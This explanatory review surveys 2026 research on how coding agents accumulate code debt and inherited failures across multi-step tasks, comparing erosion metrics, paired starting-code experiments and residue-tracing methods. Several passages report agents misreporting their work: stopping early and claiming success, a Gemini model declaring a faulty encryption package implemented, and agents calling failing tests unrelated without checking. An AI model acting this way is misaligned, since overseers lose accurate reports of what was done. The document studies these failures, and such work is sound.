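The anti-slop prompt reduced erosion by between 34% and 58%, but no model passed more checkpoints under it. GPT-5.5 had the largest drop in erosion and passed 11 fewer checkpoints. The smaller losses could be chance, especially since checkpoints within a problem are not independent and a fault at the second can make every later one fail. Under the plan-first prompt, the core rate rose slightly. It's unclear whether asking for clean code does harm, but there is no sign that the large improvement in the metrics came with more working software.

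This is less surprising because the anti-slop prompt closely matches the metrics. An agent that follows an instruction to avoid oversized functions will lower its erosion score whether or not it has understood the specification. The advice against defensive checks may also have made agents fail some tests of invalid input, though the experiment did not isolate that instruction.

Both prompts mainly lowered the starting levels of erosion and verbosity. Both measures still tended to rise from one checkpoint to the next, except for GPT-5.4 under the anti-slop prompt. A difference in erosion between two agents may therefore come entirely from their instructions.

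*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) ran a more tightly controlled test with four newer models on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems. After each turn in which an agent changed code, it received a message. In the control group, the message contained only general advice on readable and testable code. In the main treatment group, it also listed each changed function that had a complexity above 6 or contained lines that the agent's own tests did not run. Comparing these two groups separates the effect of the measurements from the effect of being reminded.

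The measurements removed nearly all erosion. Average erosion in the control group ranged from 0.05 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna, while it stayed at or below 0.022 in the treatment group at every checkpoint. The share of hidden tests passed at the final checkpoint changed by −1.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3.6 to +0.1), though some alternative analyses found a small loss that chance would not easily explain. On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rebuild Python libraries, the change was +3.1 points (−0.1 to +6.3).

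Much of the improvement came from splitting functions. In both groups, Chapados and colleagues merged each helper function that had only one caller back into that caller, then recalculated erosion. For three of the models, only 8% to 18% of the original difference between the groups on SlopCodeBench remained. Those models' code also had 14% to 21% fewer branches in total, so the agents did simplify some of it.

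They still expect simpler code to help in larger programs, and note that agents already pass most individual tests on SlopCodeBench, which leaves little room for improvement. This is a reasonable argument for clean code as a goal, but it does not support treating erosion as a sign of failure, because the treated agents had almost no erosion and still failed about as many tests as before.

Erosion can also disagree with other measures of structure. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compares two software architectures as agents repeatedly change them. It also calculates SlopCodeBench's erosion score for the same runs, and that score points in the opposite direction from its main structural results.

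### Whether erosion predicts failure

Erosion rises in most SlopCodeBench trajectories, but results for whole problems can't show whether it is related to failure. No agent solved any problem from the first checkpoint to the last, so every trajectory contains a failure, including the 23% in which erosion did not rise, and there are no successful trajectories to compare with. Erosion and test failures could both increase simply because programs grow.

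Orlanski and colleagues correlated several measures of the code at one checkpoint with the pass rate and cost of the next. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Measure of the current code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |
| Highest complexity of any function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
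| Rule violations per line | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Average complexity | −0.05 | 0.22 |
| Share of cloned code | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |

Erosion barely predicts the next pass rate. Across nine versions of the formula, with different complexity limits and weights for length, the strongest correlation was −0.14. Line count is a better predictor but still accounts for less than 5% of the variation. It may also be a proxy for the stage of the problem, since programs get longer as the requirements get harder.

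The correlations with cost are stronger. An agent tends to spend more on extending code that is long or contains a very complex function. This extra spending is the interest in Cunningham's debt metaphor, and it is a reason to measure debt separate from detecting failures.

These correlations are with results at the next checkpoint, whereas a supervisor wants to know whether the code just delivered has faults. The correlation within a single checkpoint could be stronger. But faults on this benchmark tend to persist, so if eroded code were much more likely to contain a fault already, some of that relationship should also appear at the next checkpoint.

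A case from an earlier round of the benchmark shows why the relationship is so weak. In one problem, agents built a server that runs commands and returns their output. At the third checkpoint, Claude Opus 4.6 made a wrong assumption about the type of an input and added a check that rejected valid simple values for certain files. Opus passed 93 of 103 tests, while GPT-5.3 Codex passed 100, and the gap was still seven tests two checkpoints later. A mistake like this takes only a line or two of code, so it adds almost nothing to any complexity score.

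In the other problem, a tool for analysing digital circuits, Opus 4.6 wrote a main function of 1,122 lines and implemented the same sorting algorithm four times. The fourth copy was a general helper that could have replaced the other three, but the agent never made that change. The program passed 553 of its 557 tests. The duplicates are code debt, but they came from adding features without revisiting old code rather than from a failed attempt.

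### Debt in work that passes its tests

In two benchmarks built from real projects, agents left debt even when they succeeded. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks from 68 Python repositories. In each task, agents start from an old version of a project and try to match the behaviour of a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead. An "architect" agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements. A "programmer" agent then changes the code but is not allowed to run tests. They repeat this for up to 20 rounds.

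The benchmark's main score, EvoScore, measures maintainability indirectly, through progress on the tests. Let n(c) be the number of tests that code c passes, c₀ the starting code and c* the human developers' later version. Progress after a round is

a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / (n(c*) − n(c₀)).

If the agents have made the program worse than it was at the start, the denominator is n(c₀) instead. EvoScore is a weighted average over the rounds:

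EvoScore = (sum of γⁱ × a(cᵢ)) / (sum of γⁱ), with γ ≥ 1.

If progress after each of three rounds is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the score is 0.50 with γ = 1 and 0.63 with γ = 2, because a larger γ gives later rounds more weight. This weighting is meant to capture the effects of poor early design, which makes later changes harder. But later rounds are also harder because, as Chen and colleagues point out, agents solve the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error on the rest. A low score could therefore reflect debt, difficult requirements or both.

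They also measured the code directly, on solved tasks only. For all 20 models, the agents' code scored worse than the human version more often than it scored better on the Maintainability Index, which combines cyclomatic complexity with measures of size. For 15 of the 20, it scored better on Pylint, a tool that checks conventions such as naming and line length. The agents' patches were also shorter than the human ones. A supervisor who judged patches by length or tidiness would therefore have preferred the agents' work, despite its worse scores on the Maintainability Index.

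The comparison covers only solved tasks, so it can't show whether a poor Maintainability Index is more common in failed ones.

*Beyond Isolated Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in SWE-STEPS, its dataset of chains of dependent pull requests. Agents receive each chain either as a series of requests or as one document covering the whole project. Testing each pull request separately overstated success by up to 20 percentage points, because it ignored how earlier faulty or inefficient code affected later work. Even when agents solved the issues, their code had more technical debt and higher cognitive complexity (a measure that gives extra weight to nested branches) than human developers' code.

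### Rework, thrashing and giving up

The largest loss from continuous work appears in *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark formerly called EvoClaw. It contains 98 development goals, or milestones, extracted from the histories of seven open-source projects. In the independent condition, an agent starts each milestone from the project's own code. In the continuous condition, it works through a project's milestones one after another, building on the code it has already changed.

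Each milestone has tests that the agent must fix and tests that it must not break. Recall is the share of the required tests that it fixes, and precision is

(tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1).

The score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is low if either one is low. An average milestone has about 17 tests to fix and more than 6,000 to keep passing. An agent that fixes 10 of the 17 and breaks 20 others has a recall of 0.59, a precision of 0.35 and a score of 0.44.

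Scores exceeded 80% in the independent condition, but the best score in the continuous condition was 38.0%, by Claude Opus 4.6, a model now several releases old. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score dropped from 93.2% to 21.1%. Agents kept adding features at a nearly steady rate, but they also kept breaking old ones, and these faults carried over into later milestones.

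Deng and colleagues attribute the decline partly to technical debt, but they measured test results, not the structure of the code. The starting code in the continuous condition may be badly organised and may also contain bugs. Separating the two effects requires paired tests in which agents start from working versions of the same program that are organised differently.

Bugs alone could explain many of the failures in later tasks. A test failure is inherited if a test of earlier work already fails in the code a later task starts from. Deng and colleagues traced Opus 4.6's failures from milestone to milestone and found that inherited failures and tests that could no longer run made up a growing share. A supervisor who has the old tests can find these failures by running those tests, without any code metric.

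A second AI model classified the original faults. About 57% of the recorded failure events came from logic errors, where the agent changed the right part of the program incorrectly. In other cases, the agent left out a required component or made an unnecessary change that broke something. Only the unnecessary changes resemble residue, because a missing component leaves nothing to measure and a logic error can occur in code that looks ordinary.

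Deng and colleagues compared the number of turns an agent needed for a milestone in the two conditions. In the middle of a project, continuous work took fewer turns, at one point about 0.83 times as many, because the agent had already worked on the code. Towards the end, the ratio rose as agents went back to repair accumulated errors. Over the last milestones, some agents edited frantically and others gave up early. Agents ran tests more often until about 70% to 80% of the way through the project, then less often.

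The worst scores came from agents that thrashed a lot, meaning they repeatedly edited the same files, and rarely ran tests. The best scores went with moderate thrashing and moderate testing, so some rework is normal in successful projects. The comparison covers about a dozen models, and stronger models may just have better habits. Even so, many repeated edits with few tests is a plausible warning sign, though detecting it requires the agent's trajectory.

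Giving up is harder to detect from the code. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) has 69 tasks in nine languages, each with 5 to 15 dependent steps, and agents rarely complete a whole task. Failing agents often stop early and report success after checking their work only against their own expectations. This is a clear case of unreported failure, but an agent that stops early may leave less code debt than one that keeps trying.

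## Experiments that compare agent-written and human-written starting code

When an agent fails on code that it wrote earlier, the cause may be the code or the difficulty of the new task. Orlanski and colleagues can't separate the two in SlopCodeBench, because it has no human-written version of each checkpoint for the agent to start from. In two experiments from 2026, an agent gets the same task twice, starting once from human-written code and once from agent-written code.

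### How a paired comparison works

In a paired comparison, the later task, the agent and the hidden tests stay the same, and only the author of the starting code differs. Let H be 1 if the agent solves a task from human-written code and 0 if it fails, and let A be the same for agent-written code. The effect of the starting code is

difference = average of (A − H) over all tasks.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks twice, once starting from human-written code and once from agent-written code. It solves 40 tasks in both runs, 12 only from the human-written code, and 6 only from the agent-written code. Its success rate is then 52% with human-written code and 46% with agent-written code, which is 6 percentage points lower. The other 82 tasks had the same outcome in both runs, so they don't contribute to the gap. Task difficulty can't explain the gap, because both runs used the same tasks.

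Chance could still explain the difference, because agents vary from run to run and some of those 18 tasks would have had different outcomes even on identical code. Researchers can reduce the effect of chance by using many tasks or repeating each run. They can also run both conditions from identical code to measure how much the results differ by chance.

Deng and colleagues' comparison of independent and continuous work was less tightly controlled, because requirements in the continuous condition also arrived as a stream and an agent could have several open at once.

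### CodeThread

*Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?* (2026) reports an experiment with chains of two pull requests. The framework behind it, CodeThread, makes the chains from problems in existing benchmarks:

1. CodeThread removes the bodies of some functions in a repository but keeps their names and parameters.
2. An agent writes new bodies from a description of each function's inputs, outputs, errors and edge cases. The original bodies serve as the human version. An instance stays in the experiment only if the agent's version passes its tests and doesn't already solve the second task.
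3. An agent then works on the benchmark's original issue twice, once with the human bodies in place and once with the agent's.

In the first step of one task, for example, the agent has to write `_cstack`, a function in the astronomy library Astropy that combines the coordinate matrices of two models. The description lists the functions to fill in. In the second step, the agent has to find the relevant code itself.

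The main results cover 1,377 instances from four benchmarks. The four models tested were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. Resolve rates were up to 13.1 points lower on agent-written code than on human-written code. In the full dataset, the resolve rate fell in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, stayed the same in one and rose in three, so the conference abstract is a little too strong in describing the losses as consistent across the four models.

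The loss varied a lot between benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of fairly well-specified bug reports, Claude solved 152 of 215 issues when it started from human-written code and 149 when it started from its own. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it solved 141 of 313 starting from human-written code and 116 starting from its own.

CodeThread then used logistic regression to analyze the 405 instances in which only one of the two versions led to success. The regression estimates how each property shifts the odds that the human version, rather than the agent version, was the one that led to success. An odds ratio above 1 means that the property raised those odds.

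| Property | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Higher cyclomatic complexity in the agent's first change | 0.92 (0.53 to 1.61) |
| Higher cognitive complexity in the agent's first change | 1.00 (0.67 to 1.48) |
| Higher Halstead volume in the agent's first change | 1.03 (0.69 to 1.53) |
| More lines in the agent's first change | 0.92 (0.53 to 1.61) |
| Different input validation or error handling in the agent's first change | 1.83 (1.15 to 2.92) |
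| More lines in the second change when it builds on agent code | 1.88 (1.02 to 3.46) |
| Easier second task | 1.42 (1.12 to 1.78) |

None of the four standard metrics for the first change had a detectable effect. One of them, Halstead volume, measures the size of code from the number of operators and operands in it. The intervals are wide, partly because the metrics overlap so much, so moderate effects remain possible. The extra lines in the second change did have an effect, but a supervisor judging the first patch can't know them yet.

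A change in how a function handles bad input or errors was the code-level property that did predict trouble. In one C program, the human version of `clusterManagerMoveSlot` returned zero to tell its caller that an operation had failed. The agent's version checked the error message for certain words and, if it found them, printed the error and continued. The agent left this behaviour in place during the second task, and a test failed because of it. A fault like this adds little to any complexity count and can hide other faults, much like the broad exception handlers that Liu and colleagues found in AI-authored commits.

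A language model assigned these labels. A person checked 50 of them and found that 48 correctly identified whether input or error handling had changed. Labels from a second model gave a similar odds ratio, 1.70.

Even so, the regression explains only a small part of the disagreement between the two versions (its pseudo-R², a rough measure of fit from 0 to 1, is 0.07). The researchers also had a model trace 262 individual failures in which only the human version led to success and the agent's first change differed from it in more than style. The difference survived the second task unchanged in 86% of these, but the model could link the failing test to it in only 21%.

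### SWE-Maintain

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* whether agents struggle with their own code because it is badly built or because it is already broken. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 episodes from 50 Python repositories. Each episode is a sequence of three real changes from a project's history, such as a bug fix followed by two new features. The changes are small, with a median of 17 lines in one file.

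The agent makes the first change and then attempts each later one in two settings. In Developer-History, the starting code contains the developers' versions of the earlier changes, and in Agent-History it contains the agent's. Each task begins in a fresh session, so the agent has no memory of writing the code. Pan and colleagues replayed the developers' patches in order and kept an episode only if the tests of earlier changes still passed, except for a few tests of behaviour that the developers later changed on purpose. If a test that still passed in this replay fails in Agent-History, the agent's code must be responsible.

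The experiment tested five coding systems, each with GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This gave 1,996 paired events, each being one later task attempted by one combination of system and model. Agents solved the new task 5.6 points less often when starting from their own code than from human-written code (95% interval −7.2 to −4.1), and all ten combinations showed a loss. Both settings start from identical code on the first tasks, so differences there reflect chance. The difference was 1.8 points in favour of Agent-History, so ordinary variation between runs doesn't account for the later losses.

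The loss grew to 14.0 points when success also required all tests for earlier changes to pass. The table uses this stricter standard, except in the last column, which counts only the new task.

| Agent's starting code | Events | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code | Difference (95% interval) | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) | −5.6 |
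| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) | −7.6 |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) | −1.4 |
| Passes them, and new task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) | −1.1 |

In 68% of events, the agent started from code with an inherited test failure. Only 1.9% of these events ended with every test passing. This rate is low partly because the standard counts inherited failures against the agent, even though nobody asked it to fix them. But agents also solved the new task itself 7.6 percentage points less often when they started from such code.

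The disadvantage disappeared where the agent's code passed all the earlier tests. Pan and colleagues also removed the few tasks that an earlier change had already solved, because these would have biased the result in favor of the agent's code. The result was a difference of +2.7 points for the agent's code, with an interval that excludes a loss of more than half a point.

One case shows how an inherited failure can spread. In python_unidiff, a library that reads lists of code changes, the agent had to add a function that accepts such a list as a string. The developers had wrapped the string so that the library could read it like a file. The agent instead split it into lines, which removed the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let another part of the library accept strings. The agent solved it when starting from the developers' code, but when starting from its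 own, it found the faulty splitting logic, used it again and failed. The second copy is a kind of duplication, but GitClear's duplicate count would not include it because the copy is one line long and the count starts at five.

Pan and colleagues classified the inherited failures by the output of the failing tests:

- In 28% of cases, the agent had produced no valid change at all for the preceding task.
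- In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results.
- In 26%, a name was missing or a function had the wrong parameters.
- The output for the remaining 9% was not enough to classify them.

The first group fits poorly with the hypothesis about code debt, because an agent that changes nothing leaves no debt in the code. The third group may include some failures that weren't the agent's fault. Tests from a project's history sometimes require the developers' exact function names, and 137 of the 300 instructions came from short commit titles that may have left out details. The result doesn't depend on this group, though, because when the inherited failures were only wrong results, agents still solved the new task 4.4 points less often than when they started from the developers' code.

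Splitting the events can also hide an effect of code debt. If an untidy first change leads the agent to break something during the second, the third task starts with an inherited failure and is left out of the comparison between working versions. The +2.7 points apply only to debt in programs that still work, and don't rule out that debt helped to break some of the others.

Pan and colleagues looked more directly for properties of the earlier change that might predict trouble, comparing its size, complexity, choice of files and other features with those of the developers' version. None of the six properties predicted which working agent code would cause the next task to fail, but there were only 36 such failures, so weak effects would have been hard to detect. The clearest result was a benefit when an earlier change had already touched the functions that the next task needed. In those cases,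 the agent was more likely to succeed from its own code but not from the developers' code, and it used fewer tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes).

### The parse_crontab case

A few failures did occur on agent code that had passed every earlier test. In one, Claude Code worked on parse_crontab, a library that interprets schedules for recurring jobs. The first task was to make the library run under Python 3, which no longer has `xrange`, a function that older Python programs use for loops.

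The developer added a few lines at the top of the file. Under Python 3, they made `xrange` another name for its replacement, `range`, and defined `_number_types` as the kinds of number that the library accepts. Any code in the file could then use either name. The agent instead edited the individual lines that used the old features inside one function, `next`. Both versions passed the tests for this task and for the one after it.

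Later code from the project's history used `xrange` and `_number_types` elsewhere in the file. The third task was to accept "sun" as the end of a range of weekdays. The agent solved it when it started from the developers' code. The two names didn't exist in the agent's version, so 8 of the 10 tests failed with a `NameError` in code unrelated to weekdays.

The case is somewhat unfair to the agent, because people wrote the later code for a file that contained the developer's aliases. If the agent's version had been the real one, the next contributor would have noticed the missing name at once. The case still shows a kind of weakness that the usual metrics miss. The agent's change contained no clones, dead functions or tangled branches, and the developer's fix was arguably less tidy. A static check for undefined names would have found the problem once the new code was added, as it would have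 in the Firecrawl commit.

### Why CodeThread and SWE-Maintain disagree

Both experiments include agent code that passes its tests, but CodeThread finds a loss and SWE-Maintain doesn't. One reason may be that the later task depends more on the agent's code in CodeThread, where the agent rewrites whole functions and the issue that follows usually concerns the same part of the program. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks have no functional connection to the earlier ones, and only 122 change a file that an earlier patch changed. A weakness in a 17-line change will therefore often not affect the later task.

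Code that passes its tests can also still be wrong. One CodeThread agent wrote a function that accepted two lists, where the human version had rejected them. The first round of tests didn't cover this, but a test in the second round did. The function was wrong from the start by that test's standard, so this is close to an inherited failure that nobody had yet detected. If many of CodeThread's losses arose this way, both experiments point to incorrect behaviour as the cause of most of the damage. The link between error handling and failure supports this reading, although CodeThread could trace only about a fifth of the failures to such differences.

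The two models in SWE-Maintain are also newer than those in CodeThread, which date from late 2025 and early 2026. Newer models may write sounder code or cope better with flawed code. Neither experiment ran old and new models on the same tasks to test this.

Finally, both experiments ran each task only once per condition, so small differences may be chance. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude solved three fewer of the 215 issues when starting from agent-written code, a difference with a rough 95% interval from −10 to +7 points, ignoring the pairing. Its gain on FeatBench, the smallest benchmark, was one task out of 17. The largest losses are less likely to be chance. On SWE-bench Pro, GLM 4.7 solved 179 of 397 issues from human-written code and 135 from its own, a loss of 11 points with a rough interval from −18 to −4.

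SWE-Maintain's estimates for working code also don't exclude a small loss. The stricter standard rules out a loss of more than half a point, but on the new task alone the interval runs from −3.8 to +1.6. That is compatible with most of CodeThread's smaller losses, though not with GLM's on SWE-bench Pro. Working agent code may therefore cause a modest loss for some models on some hard tasks, even though SWE-Maintain found no measurable loss.

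### Clean and messy versions of the same program

Comparing agent-written with human-written code is an indirect way to study code debt, because the two differ in behaviour as well as tidiness. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) instead compares working versions of the same program that differ mainly in how clean the code is. Trivedi and Schmitt work at SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, the static analysis tool they used to measure cleanliness.

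They prepared six pairs of repositories. For three pairs, agents made a clean repository worse by merging helper functions into their callers, duplicating logic and adding dead code. For the other three, agents cleaned up a messy repository. The existing tests had to keep passing. In one pair, the clean version had 94 rule violations and the messy version had 2,825.

Trivedi and Schmitt then wrote 33 tasks, most of which led the agent through the parts where the two versions differed most. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each task ten times on each version, for a total of 660 trials. It was given no indication of which version it had.

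| Measure | Change on the cleaner version |
|---|---|
| Share of hidden tests passed | −0.9 points |
| Tokens read | −7.1% |
| Tokens written | −8.5% |
| Returns to a file already edited | −34% |
| Different files read | +3.2% |

The agent passed about 91% of hidden tests on clean code and 92% on messy code. Clean code reduced the agent's work, mainly on tasks that spanned several modules, where it read 10.7% fewer tokens and returned to edited files about half as often. On tasks in a single complicated region, token use hardly changed. Cleaning up such a region usually meant splitting it into more functions, which the agent then had to find and read.

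The results varied a lot around these averages. Agents used fewer input tokens with clean code on 16 of the 27 main tasks and more on the other 11. Across ten runs of the same task on the same code, the run that used the most input tokens typically used about 2.5 times as many as the run that used the fewest.

The pass rate matters most for the hypothesis. The messy versions had far more duplication, dead code and complexity, yet they didn't make the agent's work noticeably less correct. But the pass rate was already above 90%, so clean code had little room to improve it. The test also covered only one agent and one model, and Trivedi and Schmitt didn't check whether the agent had broken older tests in the repository. That matters because SWE-Maintain's losses more than doubled once older tests counted.

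Some evidence, however, suggests that untidy code makes new faults more likely, at least when the task is to restructure the code. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) finds that agents need more tokens to review code with a low score on CodeHealth, a measure of maintainability. It also cites work by Borg and colleagues in which language models broke a program's behaviour more often when its CodeHealth was lower. But code with a low score often does something complicated, which could make it both untidy and easy to break. Trivedi and Schmitt avoided this problem by using two versions of the same program.

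*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested how well people can maintain agent-written code, which the experiments above did not. Programmers wrote code with or without an agent and then extended it without one. Those who had used an agent did better on the extension, but they did worse once the analysis controlled for the accuracy of their first version. Their advantage came from starting with more correct code, but they understood that code less well than the other programmers understood theirs. Early correctness mattered a great deal for people, as it did for agents, but agent-written code may be harder for people to maintain in ways that experiments with agents can't detect.

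### Broken behaviour as a sign of failure

SWE-Maintain and the cleanliness experiment suggest that code debt and failure often occur separately. Trivedi and Schmitt's messy repositories were full of debt but passed their tests. In more than a quarter of SWE-Maintain's inherited failures, the agent had left no valid change, and in many others the fault was a line or two of plausible code. A supervisor who treated untidy code as a sign of failure would raise false alarms on the messy repositories and miss much of the faulty work in SWE-Maintain.

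Broken earlier behaviour is a much better marker because a failing test of earlier work is itself a failure and doesn't have to be inferred. But somebody must have written and kept the test, and the tests in these experiments were hidden from the agents.

A broken feature may never have worked. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents on 73 features that grew over 2 to 10 stages. When the new behaviour worked at the end, agents had broken the project's older behaviour in only 3.3% of cases. Far more often, they built on a stage that they had never completed correctly. Inherited defects contributed to 72.9% of failures in later stages. The benchmark's specifications listed the required names and parameters, so unstated naming conventions can't explain most of these defects.

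Agents passed a stage's new tests 70.2% of the time when they had passed the previous stage, and 22.6% of the time when they had failed it. Weaker agents and harder features could produce this gap on their own, but when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same feature, the rates were still 72.6% and 29.0%.

### Whether agents notice what they inherit

An agent in SWE-Maintain could finish a task, run every test it could see and honestly report success while failing the hidden tests. That would still count as an unreported failure. Pan and colleagues did not compare the agents' final messages with the results, so the 68% measures how often failures occurred, not how often agents concealed them.

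An agent that continues failed work also tends to miss the fault. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 198 cases in which an agent submitted its work as complete although hidden tests still failed. They gave the unfinished work to another agent with the original request and no warning that anything was wrong. They compared this with runs of the same tasks from a clean repository, so the experiment measures the effect of inheriting failed work, not the effect of who wrote it.

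On the 165 cases from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, five recent models all had success rates between 20.6 and 53.5 percentage points lower when they started from inherited code than when they started from a clean repository. The inherited code was usually almost right, with the median case already passing 98.4% of the hidden tests. In most of the failed runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start, although the same models passed most of those tests when they started from a clean repository.

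Agents inspected the inherited code in every run on the DeepSWE cases, but never discarded it and started again. Often the problem was a file that the first agent should have changed and hadn't. Agents changed such files in 40% to 48% of runs when they started from a clean repository, but in only 7% to 15% when they started from the inherited code, although they often opened the files. They could find such an omission only by comparing the code with the request.

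In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash inherited an encryption package that failed 11 hidden tests. It read the changes, ran the package's own tests, and submitted without editing a file after they all passed. Its final message was "I have implemented the requested encryption package," which would have given a supervisor a second report of success for the same faulty work.

Wang and colleagues measured how often agents noticed their own earlier mistakes. Language models read the trajectories and labelled each stage that followed a failed one, and a person agreed with 56 of the 60 labels in a sample. The agent never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of these stages. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. Agents' own tests gave them little reason to look again. The agent's last test passed in 713 of the stages that followed a failed one, but only 24.5% of those 713 passed the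 hidden tests for the new behaviour.

In 367 stages, the agent did have a warning, because the last test it ran before stopping failed. In 321 of these, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. It had checked this in only 23 of those 321 stages by running the same test on the stage's starting code. Some of these explanations may have been correct, since 45% of the stages that ended with a failing test still passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour. A supervisor would need the trajectory to judge the explanations.

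## Tracing leftover code to the step that wrote it

Code debt can reveal a failed attempt only if some of the attempt's code remains in the final patch, and measuring finished code can't show whether it does. Goel and colleagues tested this more directly by tracing the blocks of 7,660 finished patches back to the steps that wrote them, then checking whether the task needed each block. Nearly all the unneeded code came from steps in which the agent was writing or revising its solution. All of these runs had succeeded, though, so evidence on failed runs has to come from other studies of trajectories.

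### How Delta Residue Attribution works

The method of Goel and colleagues, Delta Residue Attribution, starts from the original files, the trajectory and the final patch:

1. **Replay.** A program repeats the agent's edits in order and records which step last wrote each line. The researchers kept a run only if the replayed files matched the submitted patch exactly, as 96.7% of the successful runs on SWE-bench Verified did.
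2. **Split.** The program divides the patch into units. A unit is a block of changed lines in one file, and a new file is a single unit. Code, tests and documentation are separate classes.
3. **Trace.** The program assigns each unit to the latest step that wrote or deleted any of its lines.
4. **Label.** Simple rules or a language model give that step a role. Debugging covers exploring the code, reproducing the bug and probing, which means adding print statements or trying a change to test an idea. Fixing covers writing the solution and refining it. Cleanup means undoing earlier changes.
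5. **Revert.** The program restores the unit's original lines, leaves the rest of the patch in place and reruns the hidden tests. If they fail, the task needed the unit.

The tests act as an oracle, a check that accepts or rejects a version of the program. Necessity precision is the share of a patch's units that the oracle requires:

NP = (needed units) / (all units)

If NP is 1, no single unit can be removed without failing a test. The debug share describes the origin of the rest:

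ρ = (unneeded units from debugging steps) / (all unneeded units)

A debugging edit that the tests turn out to need does not count towards ρ, because the experiment has become part of the fix.

Goel and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical fix to `parse_date`, a function that crashes on an empty string when it should return `None`. The agent's patch has four units.

| Unit | Step that wrote it | Needed? |
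|---|---|---|
| Check on the input's type | Probe | No |
| Debugging message | Probe | No |
| Handling of the empty string | Fix | Yes |
| New name for a local variable | Refine | No |

One of the four units is needed, so NP is 1/4. Two of the three unneeded units came from probing, so the debug share is 2/3.

In the invented invoice-date patch, all the tests pass without the abandoned function `read_date`, so it is unneeded. But the agent last edited `read_date` after a test had failed, so the method would probably count that edit as refining a fix. The debug share would then be zero, although the function is exactly the kind of abandoned attempt that the hypothesis is about. The method would also miss the duplicated month table, because the table is in the same new file as the working parser and the tests need that file.

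### Which steps wrote the unneeded code

All the main runs used GitHub Copilot CLI as the agent, with 18 different models. There were 6,728 runs on SWE-bench Verified and 932 on DeepSWE, which has longer tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the average NP for code was 0.887, so on average about 11% of the code units in a patch were unneeded. The table shows which steps wrote them. The "rate" columns give the share of each role's code units that were unneeded.

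| Role of the step | Unneeded units, SWE-bench Verified | Rate | Unneeded units, DeepSWE | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | 3,315 (83%) | 25% | 2,547 (72%) | 24% |
| Refine | 438 (11%) | 29% | 796 (22%) | 27% |
| Probe | 120 (3%) | 40% | 78 (2%) | 14% |
| Reproduce | 33 (1%) | 30% | 52 (1%) | 30% |
| Cleanup | 79 (2%) | 53% | 81 (2%) | 15% |

On SWE-bench Verified, debugging steps wrote only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code units (3.9%), and these were concentrated in 55 patches. On DeepSWE, debugging steps wrote 3.7% of the unneeded code units.

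Agents left very little debugging code behind. On SWE-bench Verified, only about 2.7% of all code units came from steps that probed or reproduced a bug. About 37% of those units were unneeded, compared with 25% of the units from fix steps. On DeepSWE, about 17% of the units from debugging steps were unneeded, compared with 24% from fix steps. Code from a debugging step is therefore not consistently more likely to be unneeded than code from a fix step.

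Refining is the role closest to a failed attempt, because the agent is changing an existing fix after a test result or a review of its own work. Code from refining steps was unneeded only slightly more often than code from a first fix, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.4. The rates were 26% and 19% for Claude models, 24% and 21% for GPT models, and 50% and 41% for Gemini Flash models. Even if every refining step marked a failed attempt, finding that a block was unneeded would only slightly raise the odds that it came from a refining step.

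### The preregistered hypothesis

Goel and colleagues had expected a different result. Before the main experiments, they registered the hypothesis that much of the unneeded code in successful patches would be left over from debugging. They would treat a debug share of at least 0.40 as support for the hypothesis, and if the share was below 0.15, they would drop it and look for causes in how models are trained to write fixes.

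Over all units, the share was 0.257, between the thresholds. But 4,676 of the 4,898 unneeded units from debugging steps were in test files, where agents had written regression tests before the fix. SWE-bench Verified resets its test files before grading, so removing an agent's test rarely changes the result, and almost every such test looks unneeded. The share for code alone was far below the lower threshold.

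The researchers acknowledge that their conclusion depends on this switch from all units to code. The switch is reasonable because the hidden tests can't show whether an agent's own tests are useful. In a separate check on 271 tasks, the added tests caught 68% of the artificial bugs the researchers put into the patched code.

The definition of debugging matters more for the hypothesis about failed attempts. Counting refining as debugging raises the share for code on SWE-bench Verified to 0.148, just under the lower threshold, and gives about 0.26 with the DeepSWE counts. Revisions may therefore be a larger source of leftover code in long tasks, although refining also includes harmless changes such as renaming a variable.

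The role labels are uncertain. A second language model relabelled 10,000 steps and agreed with the original on whether a step was debugging in 89.1% of them, but no person audited the labels. The most common disagreement was over steps that the original model labelled as reproducing and the second labelled as fixing. Using the second model's labels for those steps would make the debug share even smaller.

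### What the unneeded code does

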